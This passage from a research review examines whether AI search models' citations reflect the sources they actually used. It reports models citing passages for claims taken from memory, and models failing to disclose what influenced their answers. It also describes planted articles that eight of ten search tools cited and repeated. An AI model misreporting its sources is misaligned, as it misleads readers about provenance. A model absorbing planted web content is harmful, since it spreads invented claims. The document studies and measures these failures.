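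In another version of the experiment, the researchers planted words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted any citation of that passage anywhere in the new answer. The control rate was 100%, because they had picked the passage for being cited. The raw rates after the planting were 79% to 90%, so the attributable rate was negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. Without the control, the raw rates would have suggested widespread post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the control rate fell to almost zero and the attributable rate was between 10.6% and 19.7%. The 55% in the original study comes from the same kind of passage, but Wallat and colleagues counted citations for the planted statement, so citations for other sentences don't explain it.

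### Does rewarding correct answers help?

Developers now train many search agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when its final answer matches a reference answer. As a side effect, this training might teach the model to rely on its sources and cite the ones it used. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

None of the three agents had a detectably lower rate than the model it came from. On NQ, for example, the rates were 12.8%, 14.1% and 14.7%, against 14.0% for the original. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did worse than the original (5.9% against 2.9%). The experiment could reliably detect changes of about seven points, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, and they might cite differently when they run their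 own searches. The result is unsurprising, because the agents get the same reward for a right answer whether or not they cite the right source.

### Changing a value in the sources

Researchers can find out where an answer came from by changing the evidence instead of adding to it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) look for a value, usually a year, that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages. They replace it with a false value throughout the passages and ask the question again. The model used the passages if it gives the false value, and answered from parametric memory if it gives the original one.

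When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967 and cited two of them. The answer is wrong, but its citations are faithful. When the passages dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 instead of 1977, the same model still answered 1977 and cited three passages for it.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of decided claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
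| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Within the Qwen family, the rate rises with model size, although it is flat across the mid-sized models. Size is not the only factor, because Llama-3.1-8B has a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice as large. We don't know whether the trend continues in frontier models. The four largest models in the table attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to their other claims, so readers can't identify claims from memory by looking for missing citations.

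The first version of this experiment gave much higher rates because the editing software replaced values in the text of each passage but not in its title. A passage could have the title "2016 Summer Olympics" but the year 2029 in its text. A model that took 2016 from the title was using its source, but the experiment counted the answer as coming from memory. The researchers discovered the mistake when human annotators disagreed with the automatic labels in 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. Editing the titles as well lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

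Qwen2.5-7B also answered from memory more often when the false year was further from the true one. It did so 4.6% of the time when the year was two to five years off, and 16.3% when it was 120 to 200 years off. In such cases the model may have read the passage and sensibly disbelieved it, for example when the passage dated the iPhone to the nineteenth century. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B reported the false value and added that the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as based on the passages. Without them, that model's rate of answering from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20.0%.

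The substitution shows how a model behaves when its sources contradict its memory. In ordinary use the two mostly agree, and then an answer may not have come clearly from one or the other. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of its claims, and for 191 of those it switched to the false value once the passages contained it. With the original passages, either the text or the model's memory would have been enough to produce the answer. The experiment can't show which of them did, so the rates in the table could understate how often models rely on memory.

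### Why entailment checks miss it

Abbas and colleagues tested several methods for finding claims that came from memory without editing the sources and asking again. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so 0.5 is chance. An entailment model averaged 0.51 across the six answering models, and three other entailment models were no more useful.

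The researchers argue that the support check passes because a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. This is sound for ordinary answers but doesn't fit their own test, where the edited passages no longer contained the original values and so didn't support claims from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the value. A good entailment model should have given them all low support scores, but their average score (0.33) was higher than that of the claims that did come from the passages (0.21).

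The chance-level result is therefore partly due to entailment models overlooking a single changed number. A stronger judge might well pass this test, but it still could not detect post-rationalisation when the passage and the model's memory agree, because the passage then supports the answer.

The most informative signals compared the model's predictions at the disputed value with and without the passages, and scored about 0.79 on average. But this comparison mostly shows whether the model already knew the value, and a model that knows a fact can still take it from the passages. If a system used such a signal to warn readers, at best 45% of its warnings would be right.

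### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for what causes it to cite a source. They asked the model for the capital of Uganda, once with the document "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and once with an irrelevant document. Then they copied activations, the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, from one run into the other. After each swap, they measured whether the model was more likely to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence. This technique, called activation patching, identifies the parts of a model that affect a particular decision.

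The decision to cite depends on many parts of the model working together. An early layer processes the name "Uganda" in the document, and later layers pass that information to the place where the question repeats the name. Components in the middle layers add to the effect, and the last layers make the model favor the citation bracket. It seems crucial that the same name appears in both the document and the question.

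The model's internal state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. One would expect it to be decisive if the model had cited the document because it took the answer from it. Van Dort and Heuss infer that citing may run in parallel with answering and follow its own shallow rules. This would fit the Joker case, in which the cartoon summary already mentioned the Joker and the planted words supplied Ledger's name.

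The components the researchers found do control citing. Boosting their output by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions, and weakening a related set by 40% removed 9 of 13 spurious ones. But the researchers did not trace how the model produces the answer, so answering and citing may overlap more than the researchers suggest. They also studied only one fairly small model, mostly with one document at a time. On questions that need several documents, boosting the same components only raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations from 0.1% to 2.4%.

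### Measuring influence by removing text

Another family of methods, called context attribution, measures how much each part of the input affects a statement. *ContextCite* (2024) removes random combinations of sources and records how probable the model finds its original statement each time. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

predicted score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ,

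where *xᵢ* is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and *b* is a constant. A large weight *wᵢ* means that the statement depends heavily on source *i*. The method assumes that only a few sources matter, so most weights are close to zero and a modest number of removals is enough. It is still slow, because every new answer needs a new formula. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) tries to avoid this cost by using the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each word draws on earlier ones.

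Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal to improve the citations themselves. Let *C* be all the text in the input, *E* the cited sentences and *r* the statement. A proposed citation earns the reward

log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*).

The reward is high if the cited sentences are both sufficient and necessary for the model to produce the statement. Suppose the statement about heating bills has a probability of 0.30 when the model is given only the cited sentences and 0.02 when it is given everything except them. The reward is log(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7. If the model had memorized the figure in training, the second probability would also be high and the reward would be near zero.

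The method samples several citations for each statement, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model to prefer it. In an 8-billion-parameter model that already cited well, this raised a combined score of citation precision and recall from 73.8 to 79.1. GPT-4o assigned that score by judging whether the cited sentences supported the statements, so the result shows that rewarding influence improves support but does not establish whether the citations became more faithful.

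Removing a source can fail to show that the model used it when the same information is available elsewhere. If two pages give 2022 as the opening year, removing one barely changes the probability of the statement, even if the model took the year from that page. The same happens if the model remembers the year. This may be why ContextCite scored only 0.51, about chance, when Abbas and colleagues used it to detect which claims in Qwen2.5-7B's answers came from memory.

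### Does it matter if the source supports the claim?

One could argue that it doesn't matter whether the model used the source it cites. If the agency's page gives 2022 as the year the scheme opened, a reader can confirm the date by opening the page, however the model produced it.

Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of attribution a reader may want in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative attribution points to a source that supports the output, and a contributive attribution points to a source that influenced it. They defined contributive attribution for training data, and Chuang and colleagues apply the idea to text in the model's input.

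The reply is right for a reader who opens the page to confirm one claim, because a reliable page is evidence for the claim however the model arrived at it. Abbas and colleagues go too far when they write that a passage which did not produce a claim cannot confirm it.

The reply is weaker when the model picks a page because it matches the answer the model would have given without searching. Suppose that answer is 2022, and a search returns three pages that give 2021 and one that gives 2022. The model can cite the fourth page and pass every check of whether the source supports the answer, but the reader won't learn that the other three pages disagree. The more pages a search returns, the more likely it is that one of them matches a mistaken answer.

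Other readers need to know where an answer came from, not just whether a source supports it. A lawyer who asks about a contract wants an answer taken from that contract, not from the model's memory of similar ones. The two may agree on nine clauses and differ on the tenth, so nine good citations would falsely reassure the lawyer about the tenth. A developer who finds an error has to know whether to correct a document or the model, and Worledge and colleagues point out that corroborative sources help little with this.

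Wallat and colleagues suggest that a claim from parametric memory should have no citation, or should name "model memory" as its source. Without a citation, the first kind of reader would lose a useful link. An answer could serve both kinds of reader by saying that the date came from memory and linking to a page that confirms it.

### Training models to disclose what they used

That would require models to report accurately what influenced them. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* with short factual questions. Each question came with outside information that pointed to an answer, such as a suggestion from the user, and the model had to end its reply by naming any information it had relied on. The researchers then asked the question four more times without the information. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer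 when it had the information but at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as not influential if the model didn't give the suggested answer when it had the information, or if it gave that answer in at least three of the repeats.

Eleven frontier models were poor at reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answer. Claude Opus 5.5 disclosed 10% of the influential suggestions and GPT-6.1-sol disclosed 17%. GPT-5.5 disclosed 55%, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing would score 0.50. The eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. These figures don't measure unfaithful citation, because a user's suggestion is not a retrieved source, but they give little reason to trust a current model's account of what it used.

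Training can improve this considerably. Zhou and colleagues took a model's own replies, corrected only the final line to match the repeated runs, and trained the model on them. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on user suggestions. On passages that argued for a wrong answer, from a benchmark not used in training, it rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. With two conflicting pieces of information in the input, it reached only 0.75.

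The training has to cover the kinds of information the model will receive. When a version of Qwen3-8B was trained only on user suggestions, its score for disclosing the influence of search results fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The training also has to target the answer the user reads. When the researchers trained the model to acknowledge influence in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 in its final answer.

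This is the clearest success so far, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and questions with one short answer. The method has not been tested on long reports, which need a separate judgement for every claim. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words during reinforcement learning and penalising the model whenever its citation follows them. This remedy is more direct, but they have not tried it. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that readers may trust such disclosures too much, and for high-stakes uses they recommend also running the model again without each source.

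## Which of several ranked sources gets cited

Suppose a search returns the agency's announcement, a newspaper article and an installer's blog, and all three give 2022 as the year the heat pump scheme opened. The model can cite any of them and pass the support test. The choice still matters to readers, because the pages differ in what else they contain and how trustworthy they are. It also matters to publishers, because readers of a generated answer may visit only the pages it cites.

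### Swapping two pages in a saved search

In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied this choice with GPT-5.4. The model answered 129 everyday questions by running its own web searches, each of which returned five pages. The researchers saved the full transcripts, then picked 113 pairs of pages, at most one pair per question, without looking at ranks or citations. Both pages in a pair came from the same search and supported the same fact, and neither was a copy of the other. A human reviewer later confirmed 103 of the pairs.

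In the original answers, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank 1. The share fell steadily down the list, to 42.8% at rank 5.

To test whether the order itself caused this, Selvam and Ghosh swapped the two pages of a pair, left the rest of the transcript unchanged and had the model regenerate only the final answer. Moving a page above its competitor raised GPT-5.4's probability of citing it by 7.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 14.9), but the effect was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In a check on 56 held-out pairs, the effect was 0.0 points (interval −5.4 to 5.4).

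The 42-point gap between rank 1 and rank 5 comes from comparing different pages. Search engines rank by relevance, so the page at rank 1 is more likely to contain what the answer needs, and the model might have cited it from any position. About a quarter of the pages the researchers reviewed supported none of the required facts, and such pages probably tend to rank lower. The swap compares each page with itself in two positions, using only pairs in which both pages support the same fact.

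Most swaps also moved a page by fewer than four places. The ten that moved a page all four places showed a gain of 30 points, but nine such swaps in the held-out check showed almost no gain. The 42.3 and 7.9 figures cover different sets of pages, so one can't attribute the difference between them to quality.

A source's rank seems to affect how often it is cited in some cases. One user asked whether an infrequent traveller should use Mobile Passport Control or Global Entry to re-enter the United States. GPT-5.4 cited the border agency's Global Entry FAQ once when it ranked first and not at all when it ranked fifth. It cited another page from the same agency five to seven times either way.

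The researchers also rewrote one page of each pair in two versions with the same facts, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer. The answers didn't contain more citations overall, and the competing page lost almost none, so the structured version seems to have gained citations that would otherwise have gone to other sources. It is unclear whether structure made a page more likely to be cited at all (4.5 points, interval −1.4 to 10.4). The two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When the researchers kept the words identical and only put each sentence on its own line of a list, the effect was positive across all pairs but negative in a repeated subset. These results only weakly support advising publishers to add bullet points.

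Chance also plays a large part. When GPT-5.4 wrote an answer again from identical input, whether it cited a given page changed 15% of the time, and how many times it cited the page changed 38% of the time. A publisher therefore learns little from a single chatbot answer that doesn't cite their page.

### Why constructed tests find a large effect of position

In *What Gets Cited*, Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026) of the software company Sprinklr reached nearly the opposite conclusion about rank. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two product reviews with invented brand names and recorded which review each model cited first. In each test, the reviews differed in only one respect, such as the date, the price information or the position in the list.

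Across 252,000 trials, position was among the strongest influences on which page a model cited. In every model, the estimated odds of citing the first-listed page first were at least 1,795 to 1. Staying on topic, stating a price and having a recent date also had large effects, while formatting had almost no effect.

The two studies differ in how many pages their answers cited. In the constructed tests, 86% of answers cited a single page. In the other study, GPT-5.4's answers had a median of 29 citation markers spread over six pages, so the model could cite both pages in a pair. When two pages are practically the same and the answer cites only one, even a slight preference for the first will decide almost every case. Position may therefore mainly break ties, which would reconcile the results, but neither study varied the number of citations while keeping everything else fixed.

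The difference in formatting may have a similar explanation. A test that records only the first citation can't detect that a page received three citations instead of two.

### Before and after the model chooses

A model can cite only the pages it receives. According to *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), most of the variation in citation arises during retrieval, before the model starts its answer. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in ten AI search tools. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, nearly 14 times the share those sites received from the other tools. ByteDance's Doubao favoured ByteDance's sites to a similar degree. The companies may prefer their own sites deliberately, or their search indexes may cover those sites better.

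Retrieved sources can also appear in the list beside an answer without supporting anything in it. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, collected 160,860 listed sources from Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen. Only DeepSeek and Yuanbao put citation markers in the text, and 39.3% of the sources they listed had no marker in the answer. The study's averages per answer, 3.5 unmarked sources out of 10.5, give about a third. These averages evidently cover a different set of answers, so "between a third and two-fifths" is a safer reading.

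Across all four platforms, an AI judge found that answers made little or no identifiable use of 55.1% of the listed sources. The researchers, who work for companies in the AI-search business, did not have people check those labels. Even so, an answer that lists ten sources may not be supported by all ten.

### Source type, purpose and accuracy

Two pages can contain the same sentence and still not be equally good sources for it. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models from five companies. GPT-4o-mini then classified 761,495 citations for three tests:

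| Test | Example of a failure | Share failing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The page doesn't contain the claim | 30.6% |
| Source type | A personal blog cited on a medical subject | 27.1% |
| Purpose | An advertisement cited for a factual question | 5.1% |

The scores for type and purpose come from fixed tables that panels of experts checked. A forum gets the top score for programming, where developers rely on sites such as Stack Overflow, and the lowest score for medicine. An opinion piece gets the top score if the user wants opinions and the lowest if the user wants a fact.

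Models that did well on one test often did badly on another. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions. Only 8.0% of its citations had an unsuitable source type, but 42.3% failed on accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, with 30.1% failing on source type and 12.3% on accuracy.

Seo and colleagues conclude that the three failures are statistically independent, because all three coincide in 0.42% of citations, exactly the product of the three rates. Their other figures don't quite fit this, because they imply that accuracy failed in about 33% of citations to suitable types of source and 24% of citations to unsuitable ones.

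The method may explain part of this. For OpenAI's models, the judge received the two sentences before each citation marker, but for Anthropic's, it received the text that the company's software had linked to the citation. The researchers also cut pages off at 50,000 characters, which could make a claim from a long official document look unsupported.

Unsuitable sources were more common for medicine, law and finance (38.3%) than for other subjects (21.1%). Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which counts every type of source as suitable for shopping, travel and everyday subjects. Without those subjects, the second figure would be about 28%.

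All ten models reached the same conclusion on one question about vitamin A in fish oil, so readers couldn't have told from the conclusions alone which models' citations to trust. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health accurately. Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations were inaccurate.

### Rules for choosing a source

Search rank helps a model find candidate pages, but once the model knows that several of them support a claim, rank gives it little reason to prefer one. Citing the highest-ranked page is the simplest rule, but deployed systems don't just follow the ordinary search ranking. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, 29.8% of the cited domains were absent from the first page of search results.

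Choosing the page that supports the claim most closely is better because the reader can check it quickly, but this rule favours pages that use the same words as the answer. If the model has written that the grant "has cut heating bills", an installer's blog with that phrase will match more closely than the agency's careful account of its survey. Models may already lean this way. In tests by Vishwakarma and colleagues, they tended to cite a confidently worded page ahead of one that gave the same facts with words like "might" and "possibly". Full support should therefore be a minimum requirement, with a different criterion used to choose among the pages that meet it.

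The choice of which source to cite should often depend on whether the source is primary. A primary source comes from whoever collected the data, made the decision or witnessed the event, while a secondary source reports or interprets it. The agency's survey report is the primary source for the 14% fall in bills. It is also likely to be the only place a reader can find how many households answered and which months the survey covered, because newspapers tend to leave such details out.

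A primary source may not be impartial. The agency has an interest in its scheme looking successful, so although its report is a good source for what the survey found, it is a poor one for whether the grant was worth the money. An outside evaluation or a review of several schemes would be better for that. The type of publisher doesn't determine whether a source is suitable, either. A manufacturer's page is a primary source for the price of its heat pump, but it is also an advertisement.

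Preferring the most recent page makes sense for things that change, such as the size of the grant. In the Chinese data, the number of cited pages halved with every 39 days of age for time-sensitive questions and every 68 days for less time-sensitive ones. Zhen and colleagues could calculate this only for pages with a known date.

A recent date can mislead, however. Vishwakarma and colleagues showed six models two versions of a review with the same facts, one dated 2019 and the other 2026. All six strongly favored the version dated 2026. An article published last week may repeat a survey from three years ago, so the model should compare the dates of the data, not of the pages.

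### Why five pages can be one piece of evidence

Agreement between sources is the best of these signals if the sources are independent. Suppose the energy agency announces in a press release that heating bills fell by 14%, and a newspaper, a trade magazine, a news website, an installer's blog and a council newsletter all repeat the figure. A model could cite all five, and each would support the claim. But if the agency miscalculated, all five would be wrong.

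A little probability shows how much this matters. Suppose a report of the 14% figure is four times as likely to appear if the figure is right as if it is wrong, and the reader starts with even odds. Five independent reports would raise the odds to

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 to 1,

or 99.9% certainty. If all five pages merely copy the press release, whether they do so doesn't depend on whether the figure is right. The press release multiplies the odds by 4 and each copy multiplies them by 1:

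4 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1,

which is 80%. A reader who mistook the copies for independent reports would be almost certain of a claim that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

The pages may not be pure copies. A journalist who asked for the survey data and checked the calculation would add some evidence. A university study based on energy suppliers' billing records would add much more, because an error in the agency's survey wouldn't affect it.

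Sources with a shared origin often repeat the same details, such as a quotation or a sample of 412 households. When a model finds these, its answer should cite the agency's report and identify the press coverage as based on it. Removing duplicate pages won't catch every shared origin, since a rewritten press release may share few sentences with the original.

It is unclear how well current models distinguish copies from independent reports. Zhen and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a brand appeared in an answer was the number of listed sources that mentioned it. Famous brands appear in more sources anyway, so this doesn't prove that repetition caused the models to name them. A count of mentions also doesn't separate copies from independent reports. *CITECHOICE* doesn't test this, because Selvam and Ghosh excluded duplicates and syndicated copies from their pairs.

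### AI-generated and planted pages

Text generators make copying easier. In Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* (2026), Lily Ray describes asking Perplexity for news about search engines. The answer described a September 2025 Google ranking update that never took place, and cited two marketing agencies' blogs whose text Ray judged to be AI-generated. Other sites carried the same story. Ray suspects that automated sites copied it from one another until it looked well supported. This is plausible, but Ray doesn't trace the copies to an original page.

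In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) measured how often search tools cite AI-generated pages. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected the text of 19,154 cited pages. A detector called Pangram classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The researchers describe these four figures as shares of all the sources each tool cited. That would make the figures too low, because the totals would include sources whose text the researchers couldn't collect.

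Pangram made no errors on 200 texts by human writers, but it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated text. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, about 23% of the cited pages would be AI-generated. An AI-generated page can be accurate, and the study didn't check whether these were. But such pages are difficult for a model to weigh as sources, because they may have no author who checked anything and may only restate other pages in the search results.

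Liu and colleagues tested whether search tools would cite articles on a topic that no other source covered. They invented a technical concept, confirmed that none of the ten tools had information about it, and published articles about it from ordinary accounts on public websites. Eight of the ten tools cited the articles within seven days. From the day a tool first cited them, an average of 62.9% of its answers cited the articles, and 32.2% repeated an invented detail that the researchers had planted to trace their text. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) examines the same weakness with other invented terms and claims.

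The tools were harder to influence on other topics. After the first citation, 18.8% of answers to a question about the future of programming jobs cited the planted articles and 3.5% repeated a planted detail. For an invented product, the figures were 36.4% and 4.7%. Existing discussion of programming jobs probably reduced the planted articles' influence. But the topics also differed in the kind of question asked, as Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* points out, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

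The planted articles about the invented concept would have passed most of the rules above. They matched the question closely, were recent and were, in a sense, the primary source. They also appeared on several websites, so counting sources would have made the concept look corroborated. Only a check for independence would have helped, because every article came from the same research team.

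## Kinds of disagreement between sources and the right answer to each

Independent sources often disagree too, and the right response depends on why. An answer should treat a stale page differently from a scientific dispute. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, sorted sets of search results into five types and specified how a model should respond to each:

| Type | Example | Expected response |
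|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? One page gives 10 April 1912, another April 1912. | Answer directly, without expressing doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? It depends on the city and the route. | Combine the answers without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? Some pages report benefits, another advises against it. | Describe the disagreement and summarise each view neutrally |
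| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? Pages give 35, 37 and 38. | Prefer the most recent figure; older ones are optional |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page gives 4 April 2017, another 30 May 2017. | Disregard the wrong source and answer from reliable ones |

Complementary and conflicting answers are the hardest to tell apart. Answers are complementary if one person could reasonably agree with all the sources, and conflicting if not. Someone can accept that the bus is faster in one city and slower in another, but not that humans are both fundamentally good and fundamentally evil. A page that is on topic but doesn't answer the question creates no conflict. For example, one of the Titanic results says that the ship anchored in Ireland on 11 April.

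### Conflicts that disappear on a full reading

For the query "When did Toyota first come?", Google's snippets gave 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. Cattan and colleagues read the full articles and found that the dates belonged to different events, such as the start of company divisions and the release of early cars. In 1933 a loom manufacturer opened a car department, and in 1937 the car business became a separate company. The sources agree about Toyota's history, so an answer should give the main dates and say what happened in each year.

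A model that reads only the snippets may pick one year or report a dispute that doesn't exist. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave their annotators and models a longer extract from each page, the 512 tokens that best matched the query. Even that extract can miss the sentence that explains a date. Figures that use different units or definitions can also seem to conflict even when they agree.

### How often searches return contradictory sources

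Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took 1,510 factual questions that an earlier dataset had marked as unambiguous and retrieved up to ten Google results for each. Crowd workers found more than one answer in the results for about 25% of the questions. The share was almost 40% for questions beginning with "how" and about 20% for those beginning with "who".

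Under this broad definition, two results conflict if someone who reads each one separately would give different answers, even if the texts don't contradict each other. Cattan and colleagues report that the workers wrote their answers from search snippets, so the 25% probably includes some cases like Toyota. Only one worker judged each question. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement on whether a conflict existed was moderate (a kappa of 0.615, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

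Other samples give quite different rates. *ConflictRAG* (2026) detected conflicts for about 68% of queries from AmbigQA. Liu, Ning and colleagues had used only the unambiguous questions from that dataset. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) compared the two kinds of answer that Google shows above its results, using 322 searches about baby care and pregnancy. The two disagreed 32.3% of the time, and more than half of the disagreements were about numbers. Only 1.8% of the pairs contradicted each other on a yes-or-no question. The rate depends on which questions people ask and what counts as a conflict, so 25% isn't a general rate for web searches.

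### The CONFLICTS benchmark

To test models on the five types, Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark of 458 queries called CONFLICTS. They took the queries from existing datasets of questions that tend to produce disagreement, such as those about fast-changing facts, and collected an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each query independently and then discussed their differences, and a third expert reviewed the label. The annotators could see an answer that Gemini 1.5 Pro had generated from each result, but were told to treat these answers only as hints.

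Cattan and colleagues labelled 161 queries as no conflict, 115 as complementary, 115 as conflicting opinions, 62 as outdated and 5 as misinformation. They describe 65% of the queries as conflicting, but this includes the complementary ones, whose answers can all be true. Without those, the share is 40%. Neither percentage measures how common conflicts are in ordinary searches, because the researchers chose queries likely to produce them.

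Each answer receives up to three scores:

- Factual grounding is the percentage of factual sentences that the search results support.
- Answer recall records whether the response contains the correct answer. It applies to the 228 queries that have only one.
- Expected behaviour records whether the response handles the disagreement as its type requires. An LLM judge decides this, and its verdicts matched human ones on 89% of 100 examples.

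An answer can report figures found in its sources and still misjudge why they differ. When asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model reported 258 from one source and "over 260" from another, as if the two disagreed. Both figures came from the search results, but 258 was out of date. A better response gave 279 as of March 2024 and identified the lower figures as older.

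With an ordinary prompt, the models showed the expected behaviour in 59.4% (Gemma 3 27B) to 68.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking) of their answers. Their grounding scores were above 90%, and answer recall was between 87% and 92%. When the researchers told the models the correct conflict type, expected behaviour rose by 24 points on average, with little change in the other two scores. A real system has no such label, so the 24 points are the potential gain from identifying the conflict type correctly. When the models had to predict the type before answering, the average gain was 9 points.

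The scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking show where the difficulty lies:

| Type | Ordinary prompt | Prompt describing all five types | Prompt giving the correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 71.0% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 78.1% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2% | 69.8% | 87.9% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 78.8% | 80.3% |

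With the ordinary prompt, the model answered only 36.2% of contested questions properly. The failed answers either gave one viewpoint or gave several with a strong bias towards one.

### The cost of warning a model about conflict

Describing the five types in the prompt nearly doubled the score on contested questions. But correct handling of queries without conflict fell from 78.4% to 71.0%, a drop of about 12 of the 161 queries. Prompting a model to look for disagreement may lead it to report disagreement where there is none. Even with the ordinary prompt, failed answers to queries with no conflict or with outdated pages often expressed needless uncertainty or listed several possible answers.

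Whether the warning is worthwhile depends on how many questions are contested. Suppose, for simplicity, that a share *q* of searches concern contested questions and the sources agree for all the others. The warning gains 33.6 points on contested questions and loses 7.4 on the others, so it helps overall only if

33.6*q* > 7.4(1 − *q*),

which means that *q* must be above 18%. In CONFLICTS, contested questions make up 42% of these two types together, so the benchmark makes the warning look more useful than it would be for someone who mostly looks up opening hours and release dates. Predicting the type in a separate step cost less (3.7 points) and gained slightly more (37.1 points), which lowers the threshold to about 9%.

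*Consensus or Conflict?* (Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off with questions about health and climate. Instructing eight models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to point out any conflicts in the passages raised the share of conflicting answer pairs they identified by 7.5 to 27.6 points. Four of the models also answered questions without conflicts, where the same instruction lowered a combined score for correctness and completeness by up to 5.5 points.

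### Do the results hold for newer models?

*Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) repeated parts of the study on 406 of the queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified the conflict type correctly for 70.0% of them, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A system that relies on Gemini 3.8 Flash's labels would still start from the wrong one in three cases out of ten.

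They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer the queries with the original prompt. It showed the expected behaviour in 87.9% of its answers and in 82.4% of those to contested questions. Cattan and colleagues had reported 65.7% overall for the same model. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, but Khatri and colleagues wrote their own instructions for it, and Google may have changed the model in the meantime. Two people who labelled 100 of the new answers mostly agreed with Khatri and colleagues' judge. The original 59–68% and 36.2% may therefore be too low and are poor estimates of how often models mishandle conflicts.

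Knowing the type still helped, but by less. Giving the model the correct type raised its score by 7.4 points according to one judge and 5.7 according to another. Types predicted by a model helped according to the first judge but not the second. Part of the gain is unsurprising, because the prompt described the expected behaviour along with the type, and the judge then checked for that behaviour. If the gain on contested questions is smaller than Cattan and colleagues found, the 18% threshold above is too low.

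Gemini 3.8 Flash only classified the queries and judged answers in this study, so we don't know how a newer model would answer them. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to showing this. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano wrote short reports on 100 contested topics, and just over half of the claims in the reports had at least one source for them and one against. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute statements and point out conflicts lowered this share only from 51.3% to 50.2% for Mini and from 52.7% to 51.2% for Nano. But the researchers suspect that the method also penalises good reports. If a report attributes one figure to the agency and another to the consumer association, each statement can count as a conflicting claim.

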